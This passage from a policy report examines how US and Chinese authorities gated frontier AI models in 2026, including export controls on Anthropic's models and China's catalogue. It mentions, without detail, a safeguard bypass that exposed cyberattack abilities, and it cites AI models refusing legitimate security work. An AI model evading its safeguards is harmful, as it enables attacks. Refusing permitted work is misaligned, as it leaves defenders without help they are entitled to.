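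The government restored the less protected model first. This makes sense if the main concern was who would use the model, because Commerce could approve a list of organisations more easily than an anonymous public.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, while Anthropic continued to discuss wider access to Mythos 5 with the government.

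Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time. It would give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It would quickly report serious bypasses to the government and share its new safeguards. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research, and would work with other companies on a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described these commitments partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but it made them to a department that had just shown it could shut off the company's best products by letter.

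### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce control exports of goods, software and technology. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a public list of controlled items. BIS sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately, without a public rulemaking. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China.

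Lutnick cited two powers. The first, in the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item could reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for using the second power. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The risk of a model reaching Chinese military intelligence hardly explains why a Canadian writing legal software should need a licence.

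The letter covered foreigners inside the United States by relying on the idea of a deemed export. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in California gives an Indian colleague there the plans for a controlled machine, the company may need the same licence as if it had sent them to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

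The hardest step is deciding whether a user receives any controlled technology. When someone uses Fable 5, the model processes the prompt in a data centre and returns only the answer. The model weights never leave the servers.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered three things that Commerce might be trying to control. Rozenshtein found that the model's weights fit export controls most easily, because anyone who has them can run the model. But controlling the weights would hardly affect customers and would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem. Commerce could instead target dangerous answers, on the theory that instructions for a cyberattack are themselves "technology". That might justify blocking certain answers, but banning every foreign user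 would require showing that the safeguards did not work. Finally, Commerce could treat any access to the running model as an export, but Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that this would be lawful.

Rozenshtein nevertheless called the order's legal framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. The judgement was cautious and came on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter.

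*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a later essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, could examine the letter's wording. It argues that the theory about dangerous answers is hard to apply because the letter named the models, not particular answers. It also cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

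BIS's past advice supports the essay. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that the House doubted BIS already had this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

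Commerce's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A Chinese company could copy some of Fable 5's abilities this way without ever obtaining the weights. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something close to its source code, yet the deemed export rule excludes finished programs. The comparison is sound as a reading of the regulations but less reassuring as policy, because copying abilities through a chat window may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

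The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, which could create a problem for Commerce. If using Fable 5 counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already released it to the general public and might qualify for the exemption. If using it does not count, customers' access was not an export.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay therefore disagree less than their overall judgements suggest. According to both, export law can probably cover the weights but probably does not cover ordinary use. The essay's reading seems stronger for the order Lutnick actually sent.

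No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that employed developers in Canada, sued on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It argued that no export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. An unlawful order can thus escape review if it ends before a judge can rule.

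### The published route

BIS had already tried to control frontier models through a public rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned exports of advanced chips but also created a category for model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* puts the category's threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training. At 10^15 operations a second each, 20,000 chips running continuously would reach that total in about 58 days.

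| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Exporting the weights of closed models | Giving foreign nationals access to two models |
| Which models | Any trained with at least 10^26 operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Main exceptions | Most exports by companies based in the US and certain allies; models with openly available weights | None until 26 June |
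| Notice | Published text, with comments open until May 2025 | Private letter, effective at once |
| What happened | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 | Lifted after 18 days |

One advantage of the rule was that a company could read it, estimate its training computation and know in advance whether it needed a licence. Companies could also tell BIS what they thought was wrong with the rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that BIS accepted comments for four months because the changes were so broad.

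But the rule would not have addressed what worried officials in June 2026. It was meant to keep weights out of certain countries and did not restrict customers who used a model remotely. It also exempted most exports by American companies, and its threshold was based on how much computation went into a model, not how easily someone could get round the model's safeguards. A published rule for Fable 5 would have needed different terms, such as requiring a company to show that its safeguards meet a stated standard if its model exceeds a set level of cyber capability. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS use a temporary category on its public control list to tell all developers which technical features concerned it.

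The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, but it did not finish doing so until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. That left BIS without a published control written for model weights.

The November rule addresses remote access by requiring companies to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply significant computing power to firms based in China, Macau or certain other countries. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, and gave data centres already serving these firms 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS published its text and asked for comments.

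BIS attached this control to chips, which physically cross borders, so it avoided much of the argument over whether using a computer remotely is an export. The rule does not restrict foreign customers' access to a model like Fable 5. BIS seems to have had limited control over the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

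### What the government tested

The letter of 12 June set no test for Anthropic to pass. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their approval.

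BIS therefore had the power to stop the models but depended on others to judge them. CAISI had the technical staff but worked with Anthropic through a voluntary partnership. The order brought BIS and CAISI together, and the work that followed was more serious than the letter. Government specialists examined the safeguards, rejected the first repairs and tested later ones. The FCC's robot listing, by contrast, involved no test of how the robots behaved.

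However, the testing concerned misuse, specifically whether people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. A safety mandate would cover what the model might do by itself, for example if it had access to a company's computers and a task that took several hours. Officials' public accounts do not describe tests of this autonomous behaviour.

The most direct result was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. This is a good result against a known technique, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to such bypasses is probably impossible, and said so when it launched the model.

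The fix also may not have denied attackers much, because Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but outside experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. But Fox Business reported that officials believed the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. That would have been a much stronger reason for a recall, though officials did not publish the test results needed to check this claim.

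Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the order, because the government had shut the model down over the old safeguards.

The broader changes may prove more useful than the patch. Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report bypasses and said it would monitor reports around the clock. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale would not have ended the June dispute, but both sides could have argued about these more specific criteria instead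 of whether the bypass was serious.

### What it cost defenders and users

Two days after the order, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift it. They argued that taking such tools from defenders without good reason was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing quickly (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

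That second point weakens the first, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can. The loss was probably greatest for organisations that had already built Fable 5 or Mythos 5 into their work, and for tasks where the new models were better. Neither side published figures on how many vulnerabilities went unfixed during those 18 days, so the harm to security is hard to measure.

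The harm to ordinary customers is clearer. Legion lost a model it was building into its products. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5. Few of these users had anything to do with cyberattacks, but an order based on nationality could not separate harmless users from attackers.

Some drawbacks remained after the models returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding, but gave no figure. Suppose a million coding requests include 100 attempts to use the bypass. If the classifier stops 99 of them but wrongly blocks an extra 0.5 per cent of the other requests, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each attack it stops. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so users still get an answer, but perhaps a worse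 one.

Cautious safeguards can hurt defenders too. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, August 2026) describes a company breached by an OpenAI model. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because leading American models refused too many of its requests. The senators worried that developers would make their models refuse even more if they could not predict what the government would accept.

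They also noted that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June order. Share prices rise for many reasons, so this does not show that customers changed suppliers. Foreign politicians' reactions are somewhat better evidence. Nolan reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the order showed that the administration's own programme to export American AI was "no longer relevant" to its decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Losing access to one company's newest models for three weeks gives European governments a good reason to keep an alternative, though it will not make them abandon American AI.

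Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had told officials about Mythos's cyber abilities early and in detail. If other companies conclude that this openness made Anthropic a target, CAISI will find it harder to learn about dangerous capabilities before release.

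### The precedent

OpenAI felt the effects first. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the company's next model, GPT-5.6, with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cited sources who said Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval from government agencies. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The wider launch was still on hold in early July.

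OpenAI was already working with the administration before the Anthropic order, so the order does not fully explain the company's caution. But a request from Lutnick carried more weight once Anthropic's models had disappeared overnight. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. For the most capable models, a voluntary process backed by those tools comes close to premarket approval, which Congress has not voted for.

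In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He cited Anthropic as proof that the government would act, saying the controls came within two hours of the company's refusal to pull the model back (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

Supporters of government oversight were divided over whether to welcome the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that dangerous models probably need a licensing system, but that the administration had created "the worst version of one", without agreed thresholds or formal testing beforehand. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the idea itself, asking whether the government now had a "kill-switch" to use whenever anyone reported a vulnerability. Anthropic's position was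 closer to Transformer's. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The order's one real advantage was its speed. If a model were helping strangers break into banks, the government could not spend months writing a rule before acting, and in June it acted within a few hours. But a fast emergency power can still require officials to give the company their evidence, state what would end the restriction and publish their reasons afterwards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" even after the government had lifted the controls.

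No similar letter to another AI developer has become public. That is weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, because BIS delivers these letters privately. The public learned the wording of Anthropic's letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

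## China's export catalogue, from TikTok to model weights

While the US Commerce Department controlled Anthropic's models by private letter, China controls technology exports mainly through a published list. In October 2026 its Ministry of Commerce proposed adding the most advanced AI models to that list, which had already given the ministry a say in the sale of TikTok.

### What the catalogue is for

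The Ministry of Commerce maintains the catalogue with the Ministry of Science and Technology. It has two parts, according to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The first lists technologies that nobody may export, and the second, which is much longer, lists those that companies may export with a licence. The catalogue covers know-how rather than goods, so a factory can export batteries more freely than the process for making them.

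The catalogue's main purpose was to protect China's industries and national security. Earlier editions covered the making of Xuan paper, which calligraphers use, and the July 2025 revision added methods for manufacturing lithium-ion batteries. Officials review licence applications under separate regulations, which direct them to consider trade policy, national security and technology policy. CSET notes that the catalogue itself does not describe this review. A company must get preliminary approval before it can negotiate seriously with a foreign buyer.

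Some critics want the system to be stronger. Researchers quoted in a summary on Personal Learnings called China's management of the catalogue "weak", and the summary describes the system as opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic.

### TikTok's recommender

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, while ByteDance was negotiating with American buyers, the two ministries added "personalised information push services based on data analysis" to the restricted part of the catalogue. The entry described the software that chooses each TikTok user's next video, though it did not name any company. The next day a trade professor told China's state news agency that ByteDance might need a licence and should consider pausing the talks. ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules.

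The ministry could discourage a sale without refusing anything, because the recommender was the most valuable part of TikTok and few buyers wanted the app without it. The 2020 sale collapsed, partly because American courts blocked Trump's measures. When the Biden administration pressed for a sale in 2023, the ministry said it would oppose one, and that any sale would involve exporting technology, which required China's approval. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned, but a sale still needed China's consent.

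The dispute ended in a compromise in January 2026, when a new joint venture took over TikTok's American user data and the recommender used in the United States. Oracle and two other investors each own 15 per cent of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. ByteDance licensed the recommender to the venture instead of selling it, and the venture is to retrain it on American users' data. China had said in September 2025 that it would review the technology export and the licensing according to law, but it published no reasoned decision.

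One entry in China's export catalogue helped determine who owns TikTok's recommendation system, one of the most influential in the world. The export review did not require officials to consider whether the system keeps teenagers watching for too long or shows them harmful videos.

### Manus

The catalogue was less useful in the case of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as doing research or building a website with little supervision. Its Chinese founders developed it in China, then moved the company's headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

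On 8 January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would work with other agencies to assess whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with China's rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. Manus ran largely on models from other companies, including Anthropic, so it was unclear which restricted technology had left China, or whether it had left with the engineers months before Meta made its offer. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country.

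The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, decided the case under a different law. In April, after a security review of foreign investment, it prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Its one-sentence announcement gave no reasons. The ministry never published a finding about exports, so other founders could not learn from the case whether moving a company to Singapore counts as exporting its technology.

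By July the ministry was working on a broader response. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that the ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of training data and foreign downloads of model weights. Officials also wanted to keep Western companies from buying China's leading start-ups.

### The October proposal

The Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, with 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted (ifeng, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue*, 2026).

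The draft would restrict a model's weights if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned American rule on weights.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights.
- It performs well enough against other models. This test seems to involve rankings, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets as "top-ranked".

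The first two tests cover different models. Training takes roughly six operations per token, or fragment of text, for each parameter in use, and many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token would take about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train on 40 trillion tokens. That is only a quarter of the computing threshold, but the model easily exceeds the parameter threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them on the same text would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to meet the computing test, though it falls far short of the parameter threshold.

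The prohibited entries depend more on a system's purpose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. These agents would be prohibited because of what they serve, regardless of how much they do without supervision.

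Two entries on cybersecurity come closer to regulating what AI can do. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and that controlling it would help keep AI under human control.

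Specialised hacking tools clearly fit these entries, but general-purpose models are harder to classify. Fable 5 could find vulnerabilities, but Anthropic sold it for many other purposes. If the entries cover a similar Chinese model, somebody will have to test its hacking ability before export. Entries limited to specialised tools would leave out some of the most capable systems.

### Open weights and online access

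The spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The answer therefore depends on how a foreign customer gets the model.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, online software or an API (a connection for other programs) | Not covered |
| As a lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not covered |
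| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Covered |
| Released openly for the first time | Covered, but qualifies for an automatic licence |
| Already public through open release | Not covered |

Many developers outside China rely on open Chinese models, so the last two rows matter most to them. People's Daily Online (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, had 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model in the world. Kimi K3 exceeds the proposed parameter limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, and anyone who has the weights can keep using them. Moonshot would need a licence to release a similar new model openly. According to ifeng, the ministry intends to grant such licences almost as soon as companies apply.

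Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of open models, but was not doing so. That seems right, because once open releases need a licence, the ministry can slow them by changing how it handles applications, without writing another rule.

As a safety measure, though, the proposal has its priorities backwards, because it would give the automatic licence to open release. Once a company releases a model's weights openly, it cannot get them back from anyone, including the "non-state actors" the spokesperson warned about. If it instead installs the model on one customer's servers, it knows who has the weights and can write restrictions into the contract. The proposal makes more sense as a way to spread Chinese technology while keeping some control over business deals.

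### Registration

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if they had already begun the export. The ministry set out four situations that require registration:

- A company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
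- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, changes to a foreign party.
- The ministry specifically tells a company to register.

The change-of-control condition could apply to a deal like Meta's if the technology was on the list and still in China. It would be less useful against a start-up that had already moved everything to Singapore. The final condition lets the ministry single out a company by notice, much as the American letter did, although the company only has to register.

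Registration can be quick. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cited a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which said on 22 October, six days after the duty began, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews called this an approval, but the announcement gives no criteria for accepting or rejecting a registration. For now, officials mainly learn from the system who plans to export what.

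The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. As of early December, the ministry does not seem to have adopted a final version, so the registration duty still applies and the proposed licence requirements have not taken effect.

### Thresholds or a letter

Like the abandoned American rule, the first two Chinese tests let a developer know in advance whether its model needs a licence. Anthropic had no such warning. A test based on rankings would make the Chinese rules less predictable, because a model's rank depends on what competitors release. The same weights could need a licence in March and not in June. The ministry also expects exporters to judge whether the registration duty covers their technology.

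The letter was much faster than the Chinese thresholds, which have already gone through months of discussion and a month of public comment without taking effect. The ministry partly made up for the delay with the registration duty, which gives it early notice of a sale but no stated power to block one.

Numerical thresholds are also easier to evade. A company could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters, or distil many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one. The ranking test could catch some of these smaller models if they perform well. A foreign rival could distil a restricted model through an API, which AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms the proposal would not cover. A company could also train abroad from the start and so have less technology to export from China.

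The American order named Anthropic's models and also covered online access, so Anthropic could not have escaped it by making its model slightly smaller. But the order did not cover other companies' models with similar abilities. Published thresholds, by contrast, apply to every Chinese developer, including one whose model officials have never heard of.

### What the numbers leave out

Training computation and parameter counts are rough guides to what a model may be able to do. They do not measure whether it follows instructions, deceives its users or takes unauthorised actions. A model that had passed months of safety testing could exceed both limits by the same amount as one that had passed none. A ranking would measure ability more directly, but a model that ranks first in programming can still delete a customer's files. The American letter did not require a test of behaviour either.

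When a company registers, the ministry asks mainly about the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. It could ask for safety test results on the same form.

China already uses tests of this kind at home. Many chatbots must pass a security assessment before companies can offer them to the Chinese public, and under the accompanying standard companies should check that the chatbot refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. These tests mostly cover what a chatbot writes, including about politics, and would reveal little about an agent that works unsupervised for hours. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is responsible for the tests but does not keep the export catalogue.

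## What the cases share, and whether such gates help or distort oversight

The other seven gates, like China's export catalogue, apply to a product because of some feature other than its autonomy. The agencies behind them examined different things and worked at very different speeds.

| Gate | Trigger | What officials examined | Who decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites (FCC) | Radio transmitter | Debris, tracking and disposal | FCC | 11 months from Swarm's unlicensed launch to its settlement |
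| Drones and robots (FCC's Covered List) | Radio emissions and foreign production | Place of production, ownership, supply chain | National security agencies | One day from determination to listing |
| Delivery drones (FAA) | Flight | Flight safety, operations, noise | FAA | 9 months for Amazon's first exemption; 9 years from its announcement to US deliveries |
| Robotaxis (CPUC) | Carrying passengers | Passenger safety plan | Commissioners, later staff | 8 months in 2022–23; 6½ months in 2026 |
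| Tesla's product names (California DMV) | Advertising by a licensed carmaker | Whether the words misled buyers | DMV, after a judge's proposed ruling | 4 years 9 months |
| Chatbots (Garante) | Personal data | Lawful basis, notices, accuracy, age checks | The Garante's president, then its commissioners | 10 days from ChatGPT's data leak to the order; 19 more months to the fine |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (BIS) | Foreign users | Whether people could bypass the safeguards | Commerce Secretary, on the president's instructions | One day from Amazon's warning |
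| Export catalogue (China's Ministry of Commerce) | Transfer of listed technology abroad | Size, rank or purpose of the technology; its recipient | Commerce and science ministries | Six days or less for the first registrations |

The agencies also differed in how well they explained their decisions and in what they achieved.

| Gate | Reasons given | Route of appeal | Effect on the product | Safety property that changed |
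|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Full published orders | FCC reconsideration, then federal court | Approval in stages, with conditions | Dead satellites must leave low orbit within five years |
| Drones and robots | Findings about whole classes of product | FCC commissioners, then court; a refused exemption is final | No new foreign models without an exemption | None known |
| Delivery drones | Published test criteria and approvals | NTSB for penalties; federal court | Delay, then approval area by area | Avoiding other aircraft; measuring altitude |
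| Robotaxis | Full published resolutions | Rehearing, then state court | Permission to charge fares | None in the driving; more data on stopped cars |
| Tesla's product names | Judge's findings and DMV decision | State court | "Autopilot" dropped from marketing | None in the software; perhaps buyers' expectations |
| Chatbots | Brief order, later a full decision | Italian courts | ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks | Age checks |
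| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None in the letter | Federal court, on narrow grounds | Both models offline worldwide for two to three weeks | A classifier against a known bypass |
| Export catalogue | General statements | No known challenge | TikTok's recommender licensed instead of sold; model exporters must register | None known |

The gates for satellites, delivery drones, chatbots and Anthropic's models each changed something about a hazard. In each case, officials made a specific demand about a danger they could name, such as how long a dead satellite stays in orbit or a child's access to a chatbot. The other four gates mainly affected where companies build a product, what they may charge for, what they call it or who may own it.

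It seems to matter less whether the law gives a regulator a safety duty than whether someone with technical skill examines the hazard and can keep the product off the market until the company deals with it. The CPUC has a safety duty but left oversight of the driving to the DMV. BIS has no duty to judge how a model behaves, but government specialists rejected Anthropic's first fixes and tested later ones. Eight well-known cases cannot prove this pattern, and lesser-known ones might differ.

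The fastest decisions to block products came with the least explanation. The Covered List and the order to Anthropic each took about a day, and companies had no proper chance to respond before either one. But slower decisions did not necessarily involve a careful look at safety. The FAA spent some of its time watching drones avoid other aircraft, while the DMV's case took almost five years and was about a few words.

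Agencies also got most of their changes from companies while a product was off the market or not yet on it. OpenAI added its first age checks during the four-week block, whereas the Court of Rome later annulled the Garante's fine. Tesla is a partial exception, since it dropped the term "Autopilot" under threat of a suspension that never took effect.

### Why several agencies end up with power over one product

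In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) consider several reasons why American agencies have overlapping powers. Legislators may want agencies to compete, for example, or may split power as a political compromise. But many overlaps are accidents, because Congress adds duties over decades and cannot foresee how they will interact. The result may be something "no one would vote for again". Courts can create overlaps too. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, which gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a say over car emissions alongside NHTSA's rules on fuel economy.

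Such arrangements tend to last because congressional committees guard their oversight of an agency, the agency resists losing authority, and the groups that benefit defend the arrangement. The FCC's work on orbital debris fits this account well. The Covered List fits less well, because Congress deliberately created it to keep out dangerous equipment. But Congress probably did not foresee in 2019 that the list would cover lawnmowers and humanoid robots.

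Freeman and Rossi distinguish four kinds of shared power:

- Two agencies do essentially the same job, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do in antitrust.
- Agencies handle related parts of one job. Fifteen federal agencies play a part in food safety.
- Agencies with different missions must cooperate, as park managers and border police do on federal land.
- Several agencies must all approve an activity, so any one of them can block it.

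Foreign-made delivery drones and California's paid robotaxis both need approval from more than one agency. Such cases give companies the most trouble, because satisfying one agency does not help them satisfy another.

### The argument that such gates help

Accidental gatekeepers have powers they can use now, while a new safety law may take years. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged American agencies to prepare to use "every tool at their disposal". Two years later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published after the order to Anthropic, argued that there was still no law requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI.

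Regulators can sometimes achieve a good deal with old powers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of American law, describes how the FTC used its power over "unfair" business practices to sue companies that had protected customers' data badly. Most settled, agreeing to follow better security practices and let outsiders audit them. In several cases the FTC also made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. A consumer protection agency thus changed how companies worked, as well as what they told customers.

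The institute nevertheless concluded that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Some of those powers are also easy to withdraw. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

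Supporters can also point out that these gates stop products in about half the cases. The Garante and the Commerce Department took AI services offline within days, and the FCC keeps new foreign robots off the American market. But Swarm launched its satellites from India without a licence, and robotaxis could have kept driving in San Francisco even if the CPUC had refused to let them charge passengers. Gates work best when the company runs the product from its own servers and needs the market, and they work badly once other people have copies of the product, as with DeepSeek's downloadable weights.

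The claim that gates produce information has better support. Without the FCC's licence conditions, outsiders would know much less about Starlink's near misses. The CPUC's hearings prompted San Francisco to compile its record of stopped cars, and the Garante's inquiry established how little OpenAI had written down, before it launched ChatGPT, about its legal grounds for training. The Covered List supports the claim less well, because it produces information about owners and components but not about how robots behave.

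Two agencies may catch more mistakes than one. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, compares this to fitting a car with both seat belts and airbags. Suppose an agency working alone misses 20 per cent of dangerous faults. If a second agency is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both.

The two agencies' mistakes may not be independent, though. Suppose each agency misses 20 per cent of cases overall, and in 10 per cent of cases both miss the problem because they believe a company's misleading report. Each must then miss about 11 per cent of the remaining cases. If their mistakes in those cases are independent, together they miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11 per cent of all cases. That is better than the 20 per cent one agency would miss alone, but much worse than the 4 per cent both would miss if all their mistakes were independent.

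Officials may also make less effort if they expect another agency to find the problem, as in a model by the political scientist Michael Ting that Gersen describes. If each agency's miss rate rises to 45 per cent because it relies on the other, the two together miss slightly more than 20 per cent of problems, which is no better than one good agency would do alone, though the public pays for two.

Cruise's 2023 crash gives some support to both sides. At first, neither the California DMV nor the CPUC knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Another government agency then told the DMV, which is the kind of backup that supporters of overlapping oversight expect. But the backup did not come from the CPUC, which had left oversight of the driving to the DMV, much as Ting's model would predict.

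Gersen also describes "underlap", where it is unclear whether any agency has authority. Removing an accidental gate would often leave underlap rather than put a better-qualified agency in charge. For most of the past two decades, the practical alternative to the FCC's debris rules was no binding review of a private satellite's debris plan, so it is unfair to compare those rules only with an ideal space regulator's.

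### The argument that they distort

Companies design for whatever the gatekeeper measures. According to the Institute for Law & AI, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia then modified two of them to comply and sold the new versions there. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But BIS had taken a year to restrict Nvidia's modified chips.

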